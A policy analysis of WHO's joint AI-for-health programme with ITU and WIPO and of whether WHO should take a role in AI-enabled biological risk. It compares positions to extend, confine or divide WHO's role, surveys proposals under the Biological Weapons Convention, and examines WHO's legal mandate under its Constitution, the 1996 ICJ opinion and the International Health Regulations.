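- The evaluation group chose to organise its work by medical need, such as triage, instead of by type of technology. It wanted to help governments judge whether a tool is ready for the clinic, whether it achieves its goal and whether it is worth the money. Language models posed a special problem because they can answer the same question differently each time, so one run through a fixed test may mislead.
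- The intellectual property group met for the first time and agreed to choose three priorities in May.

Three Chinese institutions hosted the third meeting in Hangzhou from 16 to 18 September 2026, and more than 700 people from 41 countries attended. *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a WHO news release republished by WebWire, reports visits to hospitals and health centres and quotes a Chinese official who said that AI was helping general practitioners with diagnosis in more than 900 counties. The three agencies had asked for examples of AI already in use and received 121 submissions, covering more than 80 countries. WHO's main lesson from them was that an AI result is valuable only if the health system can act on it with a timely referral or treatment.

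Benchmarking was on the agenda again in Hangzhou, and the programme now has a challenge that explores how to evaluate models on real patient data without moving sensitive information out of the institutions that hold it. One way to do this is to send the model to each hospital, run it there and collect only the scores. This could solve a problem that has held back medical benchmarks from the start, since hospitals are reluctant to release records and privacy law often forbids it. For 2026–2027 the groups also plan evaluation guidance, data standards and tools for regulators. WHO's release does not mention the template law that was due 15 months earlier.

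### Traditional medicine and intellectual property

The three agencies have published two documents together since the Singapore meeting. The July 2025 brief on traditional medicine describes how people already use AI in the field, with examples from several regions. A topic group led by officials from India and Malaysia prepared it, drawing on more than 150 documents. Possible uses include searching for new drugs, monitoring patients and organising the vocabulary of different medical traditions. The group wanted to record Indigenous knowledge, much of which exists only in speech, without taking it away from the people it belongs to. According to WIPO, the brief also covers the agency's 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge.

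The second, *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP*, came out in July 2026 and is a guide for inventors, companies and universities. In its introduction, WIPO says that none of the companies in the case studies relied on a single kind of protection. A company might patent a method, keep a dataset as a trade secret and hold copyright in the software. WIPO also found that approval by a medical regulator made a company more attractive to buyers and partners.

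Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* describes two ways in the guide to combine profit with access. A company can keep exclusive sales in rich countries while licensing the same algorithm to a local partner in a poorer one, or it can charge poorer health systems less for a cloud service. The guide is not binding, so companies can adopt the advice that makes them money and ignore the rest. Its advice on trade secrets is also hard to reconcile with the transparency WHO asks for in its ethical principles, because an outside auditor cannot check a model's training data for bias if the company keeps the data secret.

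### Who pays and who does the work

Much of the programme has relied on outside money and unpaid experts. ITU credits two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, with making the focus group's results possible. The grants paid for the software platform and for meetings with participants from poorer countries. ITU lists five of its staff as the group's secretariat. Most of the chairs came from universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies.

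The Global Initiative has a more permanent structure, but its funding looked no more secure in 2025. The data group in Singapore relied on volunteers and in-kind contributions, and said it would need money to expand. The evaluation group was listing possible donors, although it already had support from the Wellcome Trust and Fondation Botnar for its toolkit. WHO confirmed that it was seeking funds for participants who could not pay their own way. The meeting's report gives no overall budget.

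This arrangement suits a slow project in which nobody is in danger if a volunteer misses a deadline, but it would not suit testing AI models for biological risk, because the testers would need security clearance or something like it and would have to be available whenever a company was about to release a model.

### Has the programme tested any AI itself?

The focus group ran trial audits with nine topic groups, including those on malaria, dermatology, radiology and outbreaks, according to its GitHub page, FG-AI4H. It used the trials to check its own assessment platform, train the topic groups and produce reports for a medical journal. The trials were practice for testing and did not lead to a service that regulators could use.

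The Global Initiative has been more cautious. The evaluation group said in Singapore that it was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools" and would give governments the means to do so themselves. WHO described the work a little more ambitiously in its submission to a UN commission that November, saying that it was working on benchmarking through the initiative and that tools for tuberculosis, cervical cancer and radiology were being piloted and evaluated with its member states (WHO, 2025). The submission did not say who ran the tests or whether any tool failed.

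There is thus no public example of the programme rejecting a product, or of a company changing one because of its findings. This is partly by choice, because national regulators approve medical devices and few want a UN agency to do it for them. But the lack of examples means the programme offers little evidence that WHO could test AI systems, and better evidence that it can gather experts to work out how others should test them.

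### Working with companies

Companies have been involved throughout. Staff from Microsoft and IBM led discussions in Riyadh, where a patent lawyer from the drug company Roche also spoke. Employees of Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker, were to co-chair the working group on clinical evaluation and the topic group on symptom assessment. They know the subject well, but their employer has an interest in any benchmark for symptom checkers. The agencies said in Singapore that they would check working group applicants for conflicts of interest.

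The Chinese company iFlytek Healthcare sent a vice-president and its head of research to speak at the Hangzhou meeting, where it also exhibited its AI assistant for doctors. In its account of the meeting, *人工智能促进健康全球倡议2026年会召开* (2026), carried by the financial site 中金在线, the company called for a common system of medical AI benchmarks and presented the meeting as a sign of China's growing influence over the governance of medical AI.

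These companies have good reasons to cooperate. They want to sell to health ministries, and WHO can offer an accepted standard or a favourable benchmark that would help them do so. It has much less to offer a company whose general-purpose model might help someone make a pathogen, since a test for that risk can only delay a release or bring bad publicity. The accounts of the three meetings also do not describe the agencies asking a company for confidential safety results.

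The companies that matter most to AI-enabled biological risk were also largely absent. The list of 151 participants in Singapore includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. WHO works with Google on software for health applications, and the data group planned to check whether its exchange protocol was compatible with one Anthropic had designed for connecting models to other software. Both are ordinary technical cooperation, which is very different from supervising how a company tests its models for danger.

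HealthAI, a separate non-profit in Geneva, runs a network of regulators from countries including Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil. The United States and China are not formal members. HealthAI is developing an early warning system through which these regulators can tell one another when a medical AI tool goes wrong. HealthAI's staff have helped to lead the joint programme's work on regulation, so WHO may well benefit from the system, but would not own it.

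### Biological misuse on the agenda

The published record of the joint programme includes no session or working group on biological misuse. The subject does not appear in the programme for Riyadh, the report on Singapore or WHO's account of Hangzhou. *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* (Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by WHO staff, sets out four strategic priorities: ethics, regulation, implementation and operations. The risks it discusses are those of medical AI, such as bias, loss of privacy and harm to the environment.

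The programme's work on outbreaks is the closest it has come to addressing AI-enabled biological risk. The focus group had a topic group on using AI to detect outbreaks, and the Riyadh meeting kept that group on the interim list. It was not among the six groups that presented their work in Singapore. Better detection would also help with a deliberate attack, but would not prevent one.

In Singapore the legal scholar Ayelet Berman asked whether intellectual property rights in AI-derived inventions could slow the sharing of pathogen data during a pandemic. The meeting's report does not record anyone asking whether some pathogen data should stay restricted, a question WHO's paper on drug development had also omitted. The data group's planned protocol would record the permitted uses of each dataset, with a ban on commercial use as its example of a restriction. The same field could mark data as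 too dangerous for general release, but the group did not propose that.

Alain Labrique, who directs WHO's work on data and digital health, spoke in Hangzhou about accountability for AI agents that act with little supervision. He was concerned with how health systems should oversee these agents and reorganise work around them. WHO has not yet published the full report of that meeting.

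## Three positions on a wider WHO role

WHO's guidance on medical AI and its joint programme with ITU and WIPO have hardly touched biological misuse. Governments could extend WHO's AI work to biological risk, if they think WHO already has most of what it needs and only lacks a request from them. They could confine that work to medicine, if they think WHO has reached the limit of what a health agency can do about AI. Or they could leave pathogens to WHO and AI models to others, if they think its work on laboratories and outbreaks is more relevant than its work on medical AI.

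Hardly anyone argues about WHO in these terms. Most people who write about AI and biology start with the danger and then look for institutions to address it, and many never discuss WHO. All three positions are therefore partly reconstructed from the writing of health-security groups, arms-control specialists, diplomats and lawyers.

### Extend: build on the AI programme

The case for extending WHO's AI work goes like this.

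1. An engineered pathogen could reach any country, so the effort to prevent one should include nearly all of them, as WHO's membership does.
2. The general-purpose models that hospitals use are the same ones that might help someone make a pathogen. WHO already has a group of experts who advise governments on these models.
3. WHO doesn't have to do the technical work alone. It has spent eight years with ITU working out how to evaluate AI, and it can bring in other partners for what the two of them lack.
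4. WHO must deal with any outbreak, whatever caused it, so it has a strong reason to learn early what AI makes possible.
5. Governments can widen an existing programme faster and more cheaply than they can negotiate a new institution.

It follows that governments should ask WHO to develop a role in AI-enabled biological risk out of the AI work it already does.

WHO membership matters most for governments that have little advice of their own. Of the 141 countries covered in NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South*, 27% have a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies deals with biosecurity. A ministry in one of these countries might well read a WHO document on the subject, since it already reads WHO's other documents. NTI, however, recommends other routes, such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and international summits on AI.

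As for expertise, WHO's staff took up the subject early. In June 2023, seven months before the LMM guidance, Pujari, Reis and colleagues (2023) warned in *Artificial intelligence for global health* that large language models risked bias, misleading answers and the loss of control over private data. The duty to deal with outbreaks is better established because the IHR apply to illness "irrespective of origin or source", a definition that *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* quotes in arguing for a broad view of public health.

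*Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* argues that African countries do not need new regulators for AI-enabled biology, because many have oversight systems they could improve. For instance, biosafety committees and research ethics boards could change their application forms to ask whether a scientist used AI to design an experiment or improve a genetic sequence. This question would fit easily into WHO's advice on the ethics review of AI research.

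WHO could also add biological misuse to what auditors look for under its LMM guidance, which already asks governments to audit general models early in development. The joint programme's evaluation group could help to agree a method for measuring uplift. WHO would then advise, set standards, collect reports of attempted misuse and take some part in testing, probably by settling the method while others ran the tests. The case for extension does not support making WHO an inspector as well.

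Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The closest support comes from the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations, non-profits and companies. Soon after WHO issued the LMM guidance, a group of biosafety experts wrote the Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In one paragraph, they commended the guidance and backed WHO's framework on dual-use research as if the two belonged to the same effort, which is the link an advocate of extending WHO's role needs to make.

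But the group did not ask WHO to do more. It wanted a new international "AI-Bio Forum", an idea it took from NTI, to develop safeguards for AI models. It also wanted common rules on when and how companies may make pathogen DNA. Its list of organisations to work with on AI included the BWC, the World Organisation for Animal Health, the police body INTERPOL and a partnership against weapons of mass destruction, but not WHO.

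NTI now runs a forum of this kind, the AIxBio Global Forum, and wrote its statement on biosecurity risks in association with it. The signatories think AI-designed pathogens could become a real danger within the next few years if safeguards don't improve. They also fear that AI could help an attacker get past disease surveillance, medicines and the checks on DNA orders. They call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to respond, but do not mention WHO. At least one signatory knew WHO's AI programme at first hand. Ayelet Berman, a legal scholar, had raised the sharing of pathogen data at the Singapore meeting.

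Some authors want to copy WHO's methods rather than widen its role. Under the IHR, a government must always notify WHO of certain diseases, such as smallpox or a new type of human influenza. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) takes this rule as a precedent for AI incidents. The rule is attractive because nobody has to show that an event is serious before reporting it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) borrows another part of the IHR, the Emergency Committee, whose experts advise WHO's Director-General on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The AI version would coordinate governments in a crisis, for example to suspend a risky experiment or halt the use of a model. For monitoring models in normal times, the framework takes the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as its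 model.

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, has explained why it helps to agree on triggers in advance. In 2023 the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village, killing the daughter, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

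Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes three triggers for AI: a person without advanced training uses AI to solve a laboratory problem that used to need an expert; someone orders a dangerous sequence that AI designed; or there is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience such work requires. He pairs each trigger with a response, such as independent testing of models before release or wider checks by DNA suppliers. Because none of these triggers is an outbreak, a reporting system built on them would need information from companies and laboratories, not hospitals.

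Global-health lawyers argue in *The World Health Organization was born as a normative agency* that WHO's founders gave it far-reaching powers to make law, but that it has relied mainly on technical guidance and other non-binding tools. An advocate of extension could therefore ask for regulations, or even a health treaty, on AI. Nobody seems to have drafted either, though the open letter of February 2026 on AI and the pandemic treaty comes closest.

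### Confine: keep WHO to medical AI

Those who would confine WHO to medical AI start from the same record and read it the other way.

1. WHO's AI work is about tools that are meant to help patients. Its experts have studied how such tools fail, which is different from knowing how an attacker would use them.
2. All of the work is voluntary advice. Advice may improve a hospital that wants to do well, but it won't stop someone who wants to cause an outbreak.
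3. What an organisation has done is the best guide to what it can do, and WHO's two most detailed papers on AI have one paragraph on weapons between them.
4. Dealing with hostile misuse takes intelligence, safe handling of secrets and, in the end, the power to compel people. Security agencies and national AI institutes have these things or can get them, and the BWC is where governments already deal with biological weapons.
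5. WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks promptly. If it also had a part in looking for weapons, a government with an unusual outbreak might expect an accusation instead of help, and might report late or not at all.

On this view, WHO should keep advising on medical AI and responding to outbreaks as it does now, but take on none of the five roles in AI-enabled biological risk.

The last premise could hold even if WHO did the job well. Governments might lose trust in a WHO with excellent weapons experts faster than in one with none, because they would take its suspicions more seriously. Even strong evidence of WHO's competence therefore cannot settle the question on its own.

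The most fully developed plan that leaves WHO out is INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR, which has offices in Geneva and the United States, helps run a dialogue on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts. Fourteen organisations from countries that seldom agree on weapons endorsed the recommendations, including INHR itself, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India.

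INHR addresses its twenty recommendations to national governments. It wants each government to name one agency as the official contact on AI and biology, and to make safety testing routine for the most capable models, whether general-purpose or trained on biological data. It also wants governments to be able to red-team models themselves. When they do, it says, they should avoid confirming a danger in the laboratory if that would mean making something dangerous, and use safe stand-in experiments where needed.

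Under this plan, governments should also consider when to limit open access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. They should share information about threats with other countries and consider giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of scientific advice on AI. National disease-control agencies and public health officials have roles in the plan, but WHO appears only in the glossary, which takes its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from WHO's framework on dual-use research.

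Others favour the same institutions. NTI, in *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, calls for national institutes for AI safety and biosecurity. Donaldson (2024), in *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons*, wanted more money for the BWC's small support office, which she described as severely under-resourced. According to Panjabi, Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

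INHR assigns the work to other bodies without explaining why it passes over WHO, and it does not argue that WHO should stay out. Two further claims turn that preference into a case against WHO, namely that WHO's competence ends at its medical work and that it would lose governments' trust by taking a security role. Both claims are reconstructions, not INHR's own statements.

### What people have asked of the BWC

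Confining WHO to medicine makes sense only if somebody else takes up the problem, and the BWC is the main international candidate. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, and since 2025 specialists and governments have brought it several proposals on AI. Some would use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, while others would have the BWC address the dangers of AI.

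In the best-known proposal, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States had refused to support a plan for verification, which means checking that countries keep to the treaty. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", and NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the political opening.

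The United States gave few details of the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an arms-control specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, records that it submitted no working paper on the idea when members met that December and held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in the treaty's voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and improve checks on DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

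The annual meeting of the treaty's members opened the same day and closed a few hours later because Russia objected to the procedure, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

Even with a detailed plan, verification would be difficult. The equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons, so observers can't easily tell a medical programme from a weapons programme. Fluegel notes that some specialists think true verification may be impossible. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that AI cannot supply a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. AI could still help them collect, compare and interpret information. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, sees similar uses in overseeing laboratories, controlling exports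 and improving governments' reports, partly because laboratories now keep far more of their records digitally.

The proposals on AI as a danger are less well known but more relevant to WHO's possible role. In February 2024, scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to rehearse how a scientific advisory body for the BWC might work, using the risks and benefits of AI as their test subject. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records the exercise. Such a body would give BWC members their own source of advice on AI, so they would not need WHO's. In August 2025, NTI (2025) took its statement on AI and biology to the working group's sixth session.

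Three experts then made suggestions in *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Cassidy Nelson, who had also signed NTI's statement, wanted the advisory body to take AI and the life sciences as its first subject. She argued that AI models change within weeks while diplomacy takes years, so members should not set up the body and then spend another year choosing a topic. She wrote this and her other proposals as changes to the text under negotiation, which appears in an early version as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). One proposal would extend the voluntary codes of conduct for biologists to AI engineers, many of whom have no training in biosecurity. Another would have members practise using AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation.

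Geoffrey Otim proposed a safety framework for AI design tools, with shared filters, access levels based on risk, agreed "red zones" and expectations for audits. He wanted poorer regions to have access to the safe versions. Sana Zakaria asked that the advisory body's findings reach governments quickly enough for them to close gaps in their laws.

Opening the August 2026 session, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, spoke of recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, and the group AI Safety Asia ran a simulated outbreak for delegates about AI-enabled threats.

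CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including the text on annual reports from the advisory body. But the group works by consensus, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. The United States questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding, and wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, the code for scientists that Nelson had hoped to build on.

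The last scheduled session began on 7 December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" and urged them to agree on the report that week. The report would then go to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) cautions that any new bodies will also need money, experts and political support.

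None of these proposals would have BWC officials test an AI model. Anyone who wants to confine WHO to medicine would therefore have to rely on national institutes for testing, as INHR does. Most countries with no AI strategy are unlikely to have such an institute.

### Divide: pathogens to WHO, models to others

If an unfamiliar strain of influenza appeared in a port city, doctors there would need a diagnostic test, advice on isolating patients and a way to warn other countries, whether the virus came from a farm, a laboratory accident or someone who had help from a chatbot. The division of work starts from these shared needs.

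1. Stopping an AI model from helping an attacker is one job, and controlling dangerous pathogens is another. The people who do the former need access to models and the companies that make them. Those who do the latter need access to laboratories, health ministries and patients.
2. WHO already does the work on pathogens, through the IHR and its advice to laboratories.
3. WHO learned about pathogens from work that it began long before its AI programme. Its members adopted the forerunner of the IHR in 1951, seventy years before the first guidance on AI for health.
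4. Other bodies can deal with AI models, or governments can create them.
5. WHO's record on medical AI is therefore weak evidence either way. A good benchmark for malaria tools wouldn't make WHO better at containing an engineered virus, and the silence of the LMM guidance on misuse doesn't make it worse.

If this is right, WHO should treat AI-enabled biological risk like any other threat from a pathogen. It would advise laboratories and research funders, set laboratory safety standards, and collect reports of outbreaks, including ones that look deliberate. It would not test AI systems or inspect anyone.

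Several authors come close to this view without arguing for it. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, describes WHO's role in countering biological weapons threats as monitoring outbreaks of new or modified pathogens and pressing governments to share data. It doubts that WHO is ready to do either without American leadership and money. Analysts at the Belfer Center treat faster outbreak detection and safeguards built into AI as separate tasks. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* covers weapons treaties and global health work in separate sections of one chapter. The Global Health Security Agenda experts fit here at least as well as under extension, because they backed WHO's advice on research but wanted a different forum for AI models.

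Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) asked 13 experts to agree on priorities through two rounds of surveys and two workshops. Their paper, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, lists WHO's dual-use framework and one of its advisory groups among existing arrangements. It says governments should strengthen international treaties, and gives the BWC as an example. Its plan also includes more awareness, training and monitoring, and rules that governments can change quickly. This is roughly a division of labour between WHO and the treaties, though the paper is not about WHO's AI work and does not consider whether that work matters.

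Dividing the work leaves open who should oversee the models. *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation* calls for a new framework involving governments, companies and others. An international registry would classify biological design tools by risk, and only approved users could get the most powerful ones. A reserve would give countries fair access during a health emergency. A new body of this kind and WHO would need to communicate during such an emergency, so even a clean division of the work would require some arrangement between them.

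### Where the positions part

The three positions differ on which of the five roles WHO should take. Their one point in common is that WHO should not inspect or punish AI companies.

| Role | Extend | Confine | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Adds biological misuse to WHO's advice on AI models | Medical AI only | Laboratories, funders and dual-use research |
| Setting standards | Shared definitions and test methods for AI models | None on AI-enabled biological risk | Laboratory safety, and perhaps which DNA orders need checking |
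| Collecting reports | Outbreaks and attempts to misuse AI | Outbreaks, as now | Outbreaks, including suspected deliberate ones |
| Testing AI systems | Helps to agree the method, and may review results | None | None |
| Inspecting or enforcing | None | None | None |

Much of the disagreement is about facts, so evidence could move people from one position to another. The first question is how early WHO has the legal power to act. It can plainly act once people are ill. Extending its AI work would mean acting sooner, when a company notices a suspicious request or a model does badly on a safety test, and it is less clear that WHO's powers cover such cases. Dividing the work would avoid most of this problem, since WHO would stay with laboratories and disease.

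Advocates of extension also have to believe that people who can judge a hospital chatbot can judge, or quickly learn to judge, whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, while advocates of confinement have to believe that they can't. The case for division depends instead on how well WHO has handled dangerous pathogens, because WHO would not be judging models. If its record there is poor, dividing the work would give it a job it does badly.

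Trust matters to all three positions, but in different ways. Supporters of confinement predict that governments will tell WHO less if it deals with hostile misuse. Opponents can reply that WHO already handles outbreaks of suspicious origin, so any loss of information has either already happened or proved small. The risk depends largely on what WHO would have to know. Advising laboratories requires little secret information, but a company's unpublished test results, or the name of a user who asked about making a virus more transmissible, would be very sensitive.

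The positions also make different assumptions about the alternatives to WHO. Extension looks better if the BWC's members cannot agree and few countries build AI institutes. Confinement looks better if the BWC and national institutes both do well. Division requires only that some competent body oversee the models and that the two jobs be separable in practice. The NTI signatories fear that AI could help a pathogen escape surveillance. If it could, the people watching for outbreaks would need to know what the latest models can design, which would make the jobs harder to separate.

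## Whether WHO's legal mandate reaches AI-enabled biological risk

WHO can act on the dangers of an AI model before anyone falls ill only if its member states have given it that power or are willing to. The governments that wrote WHO's constitution in 1946 did not have AI in mind, so whether WHO already has the power depends on how broadly one reads the constitution's general wording, and on an International Court of Justice opinion about nuclear weapons.

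### The Constitution

Article 1 of WHO's *Constitution* sets its objective as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Article 2 lists 22 functions, including directing and coordinating international health work, advancing efforts to eradicate epidemic diseases, giving information and advice on health, and developing international standards for biological and pharmaceutical products. The last of the 22 is to take "all necessary action" to attain the objective. Read alone, those words would justify a WHO programme on almost anything that kills people, including war.

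A function is a job that WHO may do, which is different from a power to make rules for states. The Assembly can adopt treaties, regulations and recommendations, which differ in both their binding force and the subjects they may cover.

- Conventions and agreements (Article 19) may deal with any matter within WHO's competence, and need a two-thirds vote in the Assembly.
- Regulations (Articles 21 and 22) may deal with only five subjects: procedures to prevent the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases, standards for diagnosis, the safety and purity of biological and pharmaceutical products in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those products.
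- Recommendations (Article 23) may also deal with any matter within WHO's competence.

Regulations would reach the most states, but the subjects they can cover don't fit AI well. An AI model is not a biological product, and testing one is hard to describe as a procedure to prevent the spread of a disease that does not yet exist. Made-to-order DNA fits better because it is biological material that companies ship across borders.

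A convention is not limited to the five listed subjects, but it must still concern a matter within WHO's competence. The best guide to the limits of that competence is the 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court.

### The question about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". The Assembly reasoned that no health service in the world could cope with even one nuclear bomb, so prevention was the only remedy, and that prevention required clarity about the law. Thirty-five governments sent written statements, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the hearings.

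The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. WHO is a specialised agency, a body linked to the UN with its own members and field. Such an agency may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. In the ICJ's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges accepted that the question was a legal one and that WHO could ask for opinions, but they decided that this question lay outside WHO's activities, for five reasons.

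1. WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect people in case someone uses such weapons.
2. The Assembly had asked about the legality of the weapons, not their effects. A bomb causes the same injuries whether or not its use is lawful, so the answer would not change what WHO has to do.
3. An international organisation has no general authority of the kind a state has. Under the "principle of speciality", it has the powers that its members gave it to serve a particular purpose. It may also have implied powers, which its founders did not write down, if it needs them to do its job. WHO does not need to rule on the legality of weapons to do its job.
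4. The UN itself deals with the use of force, disarmament and the regulation of armaments. If an agency could take up the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing.
5. WHO's earlier reports and resolutions were about the effects of nuclear war. One resolution, passed over opposition, could not show that the members had agreed to read their Constitution more widely.

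The Assembly had relied on four of WHO's functions, including the clause on "all necessary action", and the Court found that none was enough. This rules out the simplest legal argument for a WHO role in AI, that biological weapons are bad for health and so WHO may do whatever is necessary to stop them.

On the same day, the ICJ did give an opinion on a similar question from the UN General Assembly, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Court could give an opinion on the subject, but WHO was the wrong body to ask for one.

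An advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges agreed that it is initially for the World Health Assembly to decide the extent of its powers. But they added that a properly conducted vote cannot give it powers it lacks. Governments could therefore give WHO an AI role by resolution at the next Assembly, but a government that disliked the role could still argue that the resolution went beyond WHO's Constitution.

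### From nuclear weapons to designed pathogens

Someone who wants to confine WHO to medicine can argue that the Court's 1996 reasoning applies almost unchanged. On this view, a virus designed to kill people is a weapon, and controls on the models, data and people that might produce it look like the regulation of armaments, which the Court placed outside WHO's field. A patient infected with a designed virus needs the same isolation and treatment whether or not AI helped make it, just as a burn needs the same treatment whether or not the bomb was lawful.

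The preventive measures the Court allowed were also meant to protect people if an attack came, not to stop the attack. WHO's own experts had accepted a similar limit in a 1987 report on nuclear war. They thought prevention was the only real treatment, but that it was not their place to outline the political steps toward it. They suggested that WHO instead spread information about the health consequences.

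The argument for a wider reading is that a virus, unlike a bomb, can cause an epidemic, and fighting epidemic disease is one of WHO's express functions. Work to prevent a new epidemic may therefore need no implied power. The Court itself quoted an older ruling under which an organisation may exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its founding text restricts them. Much AI-enabled biological risk also has nothing to do with weapons, such as the risk that a well-meaning scientist uses a biological design tool and then has an accident.

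AI's design capabilities also matter to a health service in a way that the legality of a bomb does not. If an AI tool could design a virus that current tests miss, WHO would want to know before an outbreak so that it could advise on which tests to prepare. It would not need a court to rule on whether the virus was lawful, because the BWC already bans biological weapons.

Members' later joint practice, which the Court considers when it interprets an organisation's constitution, also supports this side. In 2002 the Assembly passed a resolution on the health response to the natural occurrence, accidental release or deliberate use of biological agents, and WHO's draft resolution for adopting the revised IHR in 2005 cited it. This is stronger evidence of agreement than one disputed resolution about nuclear weapons. However, it concerns the response to outbreaks and does not show that members expected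 WHO to supervise software.

The wider reading seems the better one for most of what WHO might do. WHO may study AI-enabled outbreaks, advise on preventing them and prepare health systems for them. It has no authority to decide that a government's laboratory or a company's model is a weapon, or that anyone has broken the BWC. Whether it may test models is less clear. A finding that a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus describes a health hazard, but a security agency could also use it as evidence against the company or its users. WHO would have a stronger legal case for testing models to advise health ministries than for testing them to decide which ones companies could sell.

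### Outbreaks of any origin

The IHR are the most useful law WHO already has because they apply to illness of any origin. Under Article 7, a government with evidence of an unusual event must give WHO all the relevant public health information, even if it does not yet know whether a virus came from a market, a laboratory or an attacker.

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) contains the latest amendments to the IHR and the method by which officials decide what to report. Apart from the few diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must always report, officials ask four questions about any event of potential international concern:

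- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For example, if two technicians in a research laboratory fell gravely ill with a modified virus that no doctor had seen before, the event would be unusual because the virus is unknown and serious because it could cause an epidemic. The government would have to report it even if it did not yet know whether the infections were accidental or deliberate.

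WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as newspapers or companies. It must raise them with the government concerned, which must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's help, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. Two states that disagree about the rules can negotiate, ask the Director-General to settle the dispute or agree to arbitration. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Assembly.

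The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so, and the world needs to act together quickly. An outbreak of an engineered virus would qualify on the same terms as a natural one. The amendments also added prevention to the capacities each country must maintain, and directed WHO to work on fair access to vaccines and other health products. A committee of all states party to the IHR will help with implementation and is meant to be "non-punitive".

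A smaller change could matter more after a deliberate attack. The older text required WHO to alert the International Atomic Energy Agency if a notification concerned the agency's work. The amended text extends this duty to any other competent international organisation. If a toxin were involved, WHO could pass the notification to the chemical weapons inspectorate, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers some toxins. WHO would have no equivalent body to alert about an infectious agent.

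The amendments took effect later, in September 2026, for the few states that had rejected an earlier set in 2022. WHO (2024) explained that these states had more time to object. None of the amendments deals with AI.

### Why a dangerous model is not an event

Almost every duty in the IHR begins with an "event", defined as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A leak from a laboratory freezer can therefore be an event before anyone is ill. The guidance on notification also mentions events that are dangerous even though "no or very few human cases" have appeared.

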